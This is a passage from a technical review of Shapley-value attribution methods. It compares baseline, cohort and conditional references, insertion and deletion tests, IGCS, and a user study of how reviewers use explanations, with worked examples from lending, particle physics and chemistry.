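This measure differs from both baseline and cohort Shapley because it counts only what a feature adds when it comes last in the order. If a file records the same missed payment twice, each record adds nothing once the lender knows the other, so both get zero even when the missed payment is very informative. Averaging over both orders would give each record half the evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov say that neither version is a reason for refusal, because a reason must explain the difference between the applicant's score and the scores of people who passed.

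The result also depends on whether we average log odds or probabilities. If half of the matching people have log odds of 0 and half have log odds of 4, the average of the log odds is 2. Averaging their probabilities and then converting to log odds gives 1.05. Cohort Shapley applied to a model's log odds would use 2, so even with perfect data it would generally not measure the evidence about default.

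A lender's records can also distort a conditional comparison, because lenders usually observe repayment only for people they accepted. In the simulation, an earlier policy accepts 69 per cent of applicants. Their default rate is 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for all applicants. If the policy screened out people with high credit use, the accepted people who match an applicant on everything else will have lower credit use, on average, than all the applicants who match her. Her own credit use then looks like stronger evidence of default than it would among all applicants.

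### Two purposes and two experiments

Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between interventional and conditional methods as a dilemma. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each suits a different purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model", and conditional values, which the paper calls observational, are "true to the data". The paper illustrates each purpose with an experiment on a linear model.

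They calculate the conditional values by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. In their simulated example, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target has a value of 1 for all three features. The interventional shares are 1, 2 and 3. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, their conditional shares are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. These shares are 2.4 and 2.6 when ρ is 0.8, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

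The first experiment concerned loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk.

1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default.
2. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their interventional values and again by their conditional values.
3. They set the highest-ranked feature to its mean, then the next, and so on for up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each change.

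The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. To see why, suppose x₁ adds 0.8 to an applicant's log odds, x₂ adds 0.5, and x₃ is a copy of x₁ that the model ignores. The interventional shares are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. If x₂ is independent of the others, the conditional shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. An applicant who follows the interventional ranking lowers her log odds by 0.8 with the first change and by a total of 1.3 after the second. One who follows the conditional ranking changes x₂ first, which lowers her log odds by 0.5, and if she changes x₃ next, they don't fall any further.

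The interventional method was bound to do at least as well as any other in this experiment. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional share, so ranking by these shares always gives the largest possible fall after any number of changes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out much of this. The experiment confirms that the interventional ranking is right for someone who can edit the model's inputs one at a time. It does not test whether real applicants could make these changes, and the features included age, which they cannot change. A lower predicted risk also does not necessarily mean that the applicant has become more likely to repay.

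The second experiment used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Its purpose was to find the genes that determine how patients respond to a drug, and the model was only a tool for finding them. So that they would know which genes mattered, Chen, Janizek and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated the drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. They fitted a lasso model to the simulated response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

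Both rankings did better than chance, and the conditional one found more of the 40 genes at each point in the list. Its advantage comes from cases where the lasso keeps a gene that merely resembles a causal one, and only the conditional method gives the causal gene any credit. But sharing credit between similar genes can also raise the rank of a harmless gene that resembles a causal one, so the conditional method may not do better on other data.

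Chen, Janizek and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty lets related features each keep some weight, and calculated interventional values for it. The new model itself spread the credit among related genes. This suggests that a biologist who wants an explanation to reflect relationships in the data can partly achieve this by choosing a model that reflects them, while still describing that model faithfully.

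Their conclusion that the choice depends on the application fits the two purposes well. A refusal notice has to describe the lender's own scoring system, so it serves the first purpose. But the purpose alone doesn't determine the reference, because the two explanations of the scorecard are both interventional and true to the model, yet they give different main reasons.

### Choosing a neutral sentence, and stating the choice

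Some inputs have no obvious group to average over, so the analyst has to write the baseline. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply baseline Shapley to FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text. Its score is the probability that a text is positive minus the probability that it is negative. They explain the score of about 0.94 for a statement that a company reported strong earnings for this quarter.

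Their baseline keeps "the company reported", drops "strong", and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "this quarter" with "this year". FinBERT gives it a score of about −0.04, close to neutral. The difference of 0.98 divides as follows:

| Phrase | In the baseline | Share |
|---|---|---|
| strong | (nothing) | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

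The opening words are the same in both sentences, so their importance is zero, by the same proof as for the applicant's age. Chen and Guo left them unchanged because they carry little information about tone. Their choice of baseline was in effect a judgement about which parts of the sentence were worth explaining.

Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase can't get a negative baseline Shapley share if replacing the baseline's phrase with the target's never lowers the score, whatever the other phrases are. The share is an average of these score changes, and each of them is zero or more. This matches what a reader of financial news would expect for "strong". The guarantee doesn't apply if the replacement lowers the score in some contexts, as it might when "strong" comes before "losses".

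The result would probably change if the baseline contained "weak" where the target has "strong". The share of "strong" would then measure the effect of replacing "weak" with "strong", rather than adding "strong" to a neutral sentence. Neither comparison is an error, but a reader who sees only the number for "strong" cannot tell which one produced it.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. They list sensitivity to the baseline as a common failure mode, and trace such failures to choices that authors leave unstated. On this view, a method is not flawed because its shares change with the baseline, as long as the report says which baseline it used and why.

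In such a statement, the lender might tell the refused applicant that it compared her with people just above the pass mark, and give the width of that band, the number of people in it and when they applied. The date matters because the Regulation B commentary lets lenders calculate the averages either while developing the scoring system or while using it. An average from the development stage may describe applicants from several years earlier. If newer applicants have better payment histories, using their average instead could change the main reason given for the same refusal, even with the same scorecard.

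## Testing the rankings: particle collisions, molecules and human reviewers

Stating which reference an explanation used does not show that the reference was a good choice. Researchers have no true attribution to compare an explanation with, so they often test its ranking of the features instead. If the right features come first, switching them should change the model's output quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests for image classifiers in 2018. For example, if a network assigns a high probability to a photo containing a mountain bike, blanking out the most important pixels should soon make that probability fall sharply. In one of their examples, covering about 4 per cent of the pixels changed the classification.

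*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (2024) warns that researchers proposing a new attribution method commonly treat these tests as decisive.

### Insertion and deletion

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) adapted the tests to models that predict a number, such as a house price. The insertion test has four steps.

1. Choose a target and a baseline, and rank the features from the largest positive share to the most negative.
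2. Start at the baseline, switch the features to the target's values in that order, and record the model's output after each switch.
3. Plot the outputs against the number of features switched, and join the points.
4. Draw a straight line from the first point to the last. The score is the area above the line and below the curve, minus any area where the curve runs below the line.

The deletion test starts at the target and switches the features back to the baseline's values in the same order. A good ranking now makes the curve fall quickly, so the score is the area below the line and above the curve. Petsiuk and colleagues measured the whole area under each curve, which suits a classifier whose confidence ends near zero. A predicted house price doesn't, so Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and the line instead, and call it the *area between the curves*, or ABC.

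Suppose a model adds up its inputs and outputs 10 at the baseline. Switching feature A adds 5, switching B adds 2 and switching C subtracts 1, so the output at the target is 16. The straight line passes through 10, 12, 14 and 16. The curve and the line meet at both ends, so the area between them is the sum of the gaps at the two middle points.

| Order | Outputs | Insertion ABC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10, 15, 17, 16 | 6 |
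| A, C, B | 10, 15, 14, 16 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 10, 12, 17, 16 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 10, 12, 11, 16 | −3 |
| C, A, B | 10, 9, 14, 16 | −3 |
| C, B, A | 10, 9, 11, 16 | −6 |

The Shapley values are 5, 2 and −1, and ranking the features in that order gives the highest score. The deletion test gives the same six scores. They average zero, so a random ranking of an additive model's features has an expected score of zero. When features interact, the expected score of a random ranking can be above or below zero on either test, but Hama and colleagues prove that the two expected scores still add up to zero.

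The tests use only the order of the features, so shares of 100, 1 and 0.9 would also score 6, even though they describe this model badly.

### When the Shapley order is not the best

Even exact Shapley values do not always produce the best order. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, switching A, B or both adds 6, and switching C always adds 2. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 3, 3 and 2, so C is switched last, but switching it second would raise the output to 8 one step sooner.

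| Order | Insertion outputs | Insertion ABC | Deletion outputs | Deletion ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 6, 6, 8 | 4 | 8, 8, 2, 0 | −2 |
| A, C, B | 0, 6, 8, 8 | 6 | 8, 8, 6, 0 | −6 |

A ranking scores better on the insertion test if it leaves the redundant B until last. In the deletion test, the output stays high until both A and B are removed, so a ranking scores better if it puts them next to each other. The Shapley order gets the best possible deletion score here but not the best insertion score.

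Hama and colleagues show that this problem does not arise when the model is an increasing function of a sum, as logistic regression is. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the sum. Switching the features in order from the largest amount to the smallest makes the sum, and therefore the output, as high as possible at every step, and ranking the features by Shapley value gives the same order.

### Which values make up the curve

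These tests compute outputs at hybrid points, as baseline Shapley does. A second paper, *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023), adds a version without hybrid points. After each switch, this version averages the predictions over the cohort for the features switched so far. This average is cohort Shapley's value function.

With only two features, a Shapley ranking always gets the best insertion score on curves made from its own value function. The difference between the two Shapley values equals v({1}) − v({2}), so inserting the feature with the larger Shapley value first gives the higher curve. If baseline and cohort Shapley rank the two features differently, each method therefore scores better than the other on curves made from its own value function.

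A courier charges $1 per kilogram to ship four parcels. The target parcel is large and weighs 8 kg. The others are a large parcel of 12 kg and two small ones of 2 kg each, so the average fee is $6. Baseline Shapley, with the average parcel as the baseline, attributes $2 to weight and $0 to size. Cohort Shapley with exact matching attributes $0 to weight and $2 to size, because the large parcels cost $10 on average to ship.

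| Order | ABC from hybrid points | ABC from cohort averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, size (baseline Shapley) | 1 | 1 |
| Size, weight (cohort Shapley) | −1 | 3 |

We can't tell from either score whether the person asking wants to know about the tariff or the parcels. With more features, redundancy can make a method lose its own test, as in the example with A, B and C, but the method still has an advantage.

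The baseline used to draw the curve also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred photo rather than onto a plain grey background, where the first pixels could form an oval that the network mistakes for a balloon. The first paper by Hama and colleagues also describes a problem that Fel and colleagues raised in 2021: an insertion test that starts from a blurred image may suggest that a classification depends on many pixels, while a deletion test that ends at an image altered to fool the network may suggest that it depends on only a few. Hama and colleagues consider both answers correct because they address different questions.

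A test called ROAR avoids running a trained model on strange inputs by removing features from the training data and retraining. A good ranking makes the retrained model's accuracy fall quickly. Retraining takes much more computing time, and the test measures how accurate new models are without a feature rather than how the original model used it.

### Electron collisions

The first paper draws all its curves from hybrid points. It compares six methods: kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME, and three others that use a neural network's gradients or internal activity. It tests them on house prices in Bangalore, where all but two of the inputs are yes-or-no features, and on data from the physics laboratory CERN. Kernel SHAP did best overall, and integrated gradients came close in much less time. With a single baseline, kernel SHAP estimates baseline Shapley, so it was judged on curves made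 from its own value function. The paper did not test cohort Shapley.

The second paper includes it, using the CERN data again. Each case is a collision that produced two electrons or positrons. A neural network predicts the pair's invariant mass from 16 features, including the particles' energies, momenta and charges. Physicists calculate this mass from the energies and momenta. For the cohorts, two collisions count as similar on a feature if their values differ by at most a tenth of the feature's range. The scores are averages over 2,000 collisions that the network did not train on.

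| Method | Cohort averages: insertion | Cohort averages: deletion | Hybrid points: insertion | Hybrid points: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.21 | 9.18 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| IGCS | 9.73 | 8.84 | 6.08 | 6.18 |
| Distance-weighted averages | 6.57 | 5.87 | 8.76 | 9.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.26 | 2.19 | 18.29 | 16.32 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | – | 18.54 | 16.75 |
| Uniqueness Shapley | 1.24 | 3.12 | – | – |
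| Random order | −0.46 | 0.41 | – | – |

IGCS, which the next part explains, is a fast approximation to cohort Shapley. The distance-weighted method averages the predictions for recorded collisions, giving more weight to collisions closer to the target. Hama and colleagues did not run kernel SHAP in the first test because it would have needed a calculation for every pair of collisions.

The order of the methods reverses between the two tests. Cohort Shapley scores more than four times as high as integrated gradients on cohort averages, but about a third as high on hybrid points. Hama and colleagues expected each family of methods to do better on its own curves, and they acknowledge that the cohort-average test can seem unfair to interventional methods. They prefer cohort averages because they object to unrealistic inputs, not because of the scores.

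The two tests also use different references, which adds to the reversal. To choose the baseline for the hybrid curves, Hama and colleagues take the 20 nearest collisions that differ from the target on all 16 features, then pick the one whose prediction differs most from the target's. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients also use this baseline to rank the features. Cohort Shapley ranks them by comparing the target with all the collisions, so the hybrid curves test its ranking on a comparison it was not designed to explain. The larger scores on the hybrid curves partly reflect the choice of a baseline with a very different prediction, so only scores within one column are comparable.

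Uniqueness Shapley never uses the predictions. Its value function is −log₂ of the cohort's size, so a feature gets a large share when few collisions resemble the target on it. It still beats integrated gradients on the cohort deletion test, by 3.12 to 2.19. Part of a high score on cohort curves may therefore come from finding the features on which the target is unusual, whether or not the network relies on them.

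### Why exact values are expensive

Baseline and cohort Shapley both need a value for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The times below are for a single passenger in the Titanic data or a single area in the Boston data, calculated from the running times that Mase and colleagues reported.

| Data | Features | Subsets | Cohorts | Average case as baseline | Every case as baseline |
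|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 6 | 64 | 0.006 s | 0.021 s | 0.031 s |
| Boston | 13 | 8,192 | 2.8 s | 18.8 s | 41.5 s |

Boston has 128 times as many subsets, but each case takes about 460 times as long with cohorts and over 1,300 times as long with every case as a baseline. If the time only doubled with each extra feature, the cohort calculation for one Boston area would take about six minutes with 20 features and four days with 30.

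Linear models and decision trees allow shortcuts for computing exact Shapley values. When a model's form is unknown, the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Integrated gradients avoids this by following a single path instead of evaluating every subset of features, but it works only for models whose gradients can be calculated.

### Fading cases out of the cohort

Hama and colleagues apply the same idea to cohorts in integrated gradient cohort Shapley, or IGCS. Cohort Shapley removes a recorded case from the cohort as soon as it differs from the target on an included feature, whereas IGCS gradually reduces the case's weight.

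1. Every recorded case starts with a weight of 1, so the weighted average prediction is the average over everyone.
2. A setting α rises from 0 to 1. Each feature on which a case differs from the target multiplies the case's weight by 1 − α, so a case that differs on three features has a weight of (1 − α)³.
3. At each of, say, 50 values of α, the method calculates how fast the weighted average would change if the setting rose for one feature alone. It does this for every feature.
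4. A feature's share is the average of these rates.

At α = 1, only cases that resemble the target on every feature still have weight. The shares therefore add up to the same total as in cohort Shapley, apart from the error of using a limited number of steps. The slopes come from the weights, not the model, so IGCS works with yes-or-no features and even with models whose output jumps. It needs only the recorded cases and a number for each case.

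In the courier example, at α = ½ the target has a weight of 1 in the average, the other large parcel ½, and the two small ones ¼ each. The weighted average fee is $7.50 at this point, having started at $6, and it reaches $8 at the end of the path. Over the whole path, IGCS attributes 2.19 to parcel size and −0.19 to parcel weight, while cohort Shapley attributes 2 and 0.

Each step takes work proportional to the number of cases times the number of features. For 2,000 cases and 1,024 features, this is about 2 million small calculations, whereas the number of subsets of 1,024 features has 309 digits.

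On the 16 collision features, where cohort Shapley can be calculated exactly, IGCS gets 95 and 96 per cent of cohort Shapley's scores on the cohort curves. It also does nearly as well at explaining the network's error for each collision. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients cannot explain these errors in the same way, because nobody knows the true mass for a hybrid collision.

Hama and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect integrated gradients and Shapley values to agree closely when there are many features. If each setting can vary separately, the other cases have almost no weight under most combinations of settings. The weighted average is then nearly a sum of simple products, for which the two methods agree exactly. For example, if 2,000 other cases each differ from the target on at least a tenth of 1,024 features, their combined weight exceeds 0.01 for at most 0.34 per cent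 of combinations, according to the researchers' bound.

But IGCS follows a single path, and its average changes mostly near the start, where the other cases still have considerable weight. If every other case differs on exactly 102 features, about 96 per cent of the change from the overall average to the target's prediction happens by α = 0.1. The theorem gives little information about this part of the path, so the collision results are better evidence for IGCS than the theorem is.

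### Molecules with 1,024 features

In the chemistry problem, a neural network with a single hidden layer predicts logP, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fats than in water. Each of the 1,024 features records whether the molecule contains certain local structures. A hash function maps 45,033 possible structures to these features, so about 44 share each one on average. The test covers 2,000 molecules.

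Exact cohort Shapley is out of the question here. Hama and colleagues compare IGCS with the usual alternative, estimating cohort Shapley by random sampling.

| Method | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,049 random samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 random samples | 0.071 | 0.060 | 14.8 |
| 500,000 random samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.5 |
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.5 |
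| IGCS, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.7 |

The curves are presumably made of cohort averages, as in the main collision test. That choice matters less here because IGCS and random sampling both estimate the same cohort Shapley values, so neither is judged by the other's definition of importance. Random sampling is right on average, but with so many features its errors put them in the wrong order. IGCS scores about twice as high on insertion as random sampling with half a million samples, and takes less than a hundredth of the time. This comparison shows which ranking moves the curve faster, but not how close the IGCS shares are to the exact ones.

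Hama and colleagues also checked some shares against chemistry. A randomly picked molecule has a recorded logP of 2.88, while the average is 1.22. IGCS gives a negative share to the feature that represents nitrogen, which makes molecules more soluble in water. It gives the largest positive share to a carbon and hydrogen group in the molecule's ring. Both signs match the Wildman–Crippen values, a standard table of how much each fragment contributes to logP.

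The logP values recorded in this data set are sums of contributions like those in the table, which makes the table an unusually good check. The sizes are much less similar. The table gives −0.32 for each of two nitrogen fragments, while the IGCS share of the nitrogen feature is −0.017. We should not expect an exact match, because a cohort share measures a difference from the average molecule and splits credit among related features.

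Hama and colleagues also used IGCS to study the molecule with the largest prediction error. They calculated the shares twice, once for the recorded logP and once for the prediction. One feature's share was 0.032 for the recorded value but only 0.009 for the prediction. Only 26 of the 2,000 molecules have this feature, so the network may have seen too few examples to learn its effect.

### A score that accepts any baseline

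Some researchers test whether the shares add up instead of using rankings. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations this way for networks that simulate physical processes such as waves and airflow, where the features are points or regions of a grid. It trains a second network to produce Shapley values in one pass, and that network then works on grids of different sizes.

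They call the score faithfulness. To calculate it, they draw 10,000 random subsets of the features. For each subset, they add up the members' shares and compare the sum with the change in the model's output when only those members have the target's values. The score is a weighted R², the usual measure of how well one set of numbers predicts another. A score of 1 means the sums are exactly right for every subset.

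The score does not show whether the baseline was sensible, because the shares for an additive model add up exactly with every baseline. The refused applicant's scorecard would score 1 whether the baseline was the average of all applicants or people just above the pass mark, although the main reason for the refusal would be payment history with the first baseline and credit use with the second.

The faithfulness score also falls when features interact, even if the Shapley values are accurate. On a simulation of shallow water with 64 grid cells, the shares from OperatorSHAP had a correlation of 0.996 with carefully computed reference values, but their faithfulness score was only 0.57 because a single number per cell can't describe the interactions between cells.

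Stiller and colleagues mostly use a baseline of zero because it is easy to interpret and allows comparisons between cases. They note that in some simulations this baseline creates physically implausible inputs that disrupt the network's predictions. A high faithfulness score can't rule this out, because the score is calculated from the network's outputs for those same inputs.

### What reviewers did with the explanations

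User studies can test whether explanations help people make better decisions. In April 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reported 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and real card payments. The models were logistic regressions and boosted decision trees.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a chart of the four features with the largest shares, and short sentences generated from those shares. They could also look up the case's data. They decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The kind of Shapley value varied at random while the layout stayed the same. Some cases had no explanation.

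The eight kinds did not include cohort Shapley. The closest was a conditional version that draws the missing features from cases near the target. Like the method of Aas and colleagues, however, it combines those features with the target's own values before running the model. Another version uses only reference cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range, as a lender might compare a refused applicant with people just above the pass mark.

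The table's insertion and deletion scores use the whole area under the curve to measure how fast the model's certainty changes. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. The last three columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average of all the explanations.

| Reference | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
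|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Feature means | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Values drawn evenly from a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Recorded cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional, from nearby cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual cases | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
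| Cases with chosen predictions | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The benchmark scores did not predict which explanations people would find clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the cases with chosen predictions had the best insertion score, but participants found these two the most confusing. They found the version that draws each feature separately the clearest, although it ignores relationships between features. In a regression that adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience, better benchmark scores did not go with greater clarity or confidence. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

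No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy, but the conditional version raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58 per cent. The paper treats this as a warning that people may rely too much on the model. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. For the version that draws each feature separately, the estimated odds ratio was 1.19, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a useful improvement.

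The conditional version may also have had a technical disadvantage. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained networks to approximate each kind of Shapley value. The top feature matched that of the slower reference calculation in 90 per cent of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63 per cent for the conditional version and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one. Participants who saw those last two versions were therefore often judging explanations with the wrong top feature.

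The model's error had by far the largest effect of any factor in the accuracy analysis. Participants were less likely to decide correctly the further the model's score was from the truth, which suggests that many of them followed the score regardless of which features the chart showed.
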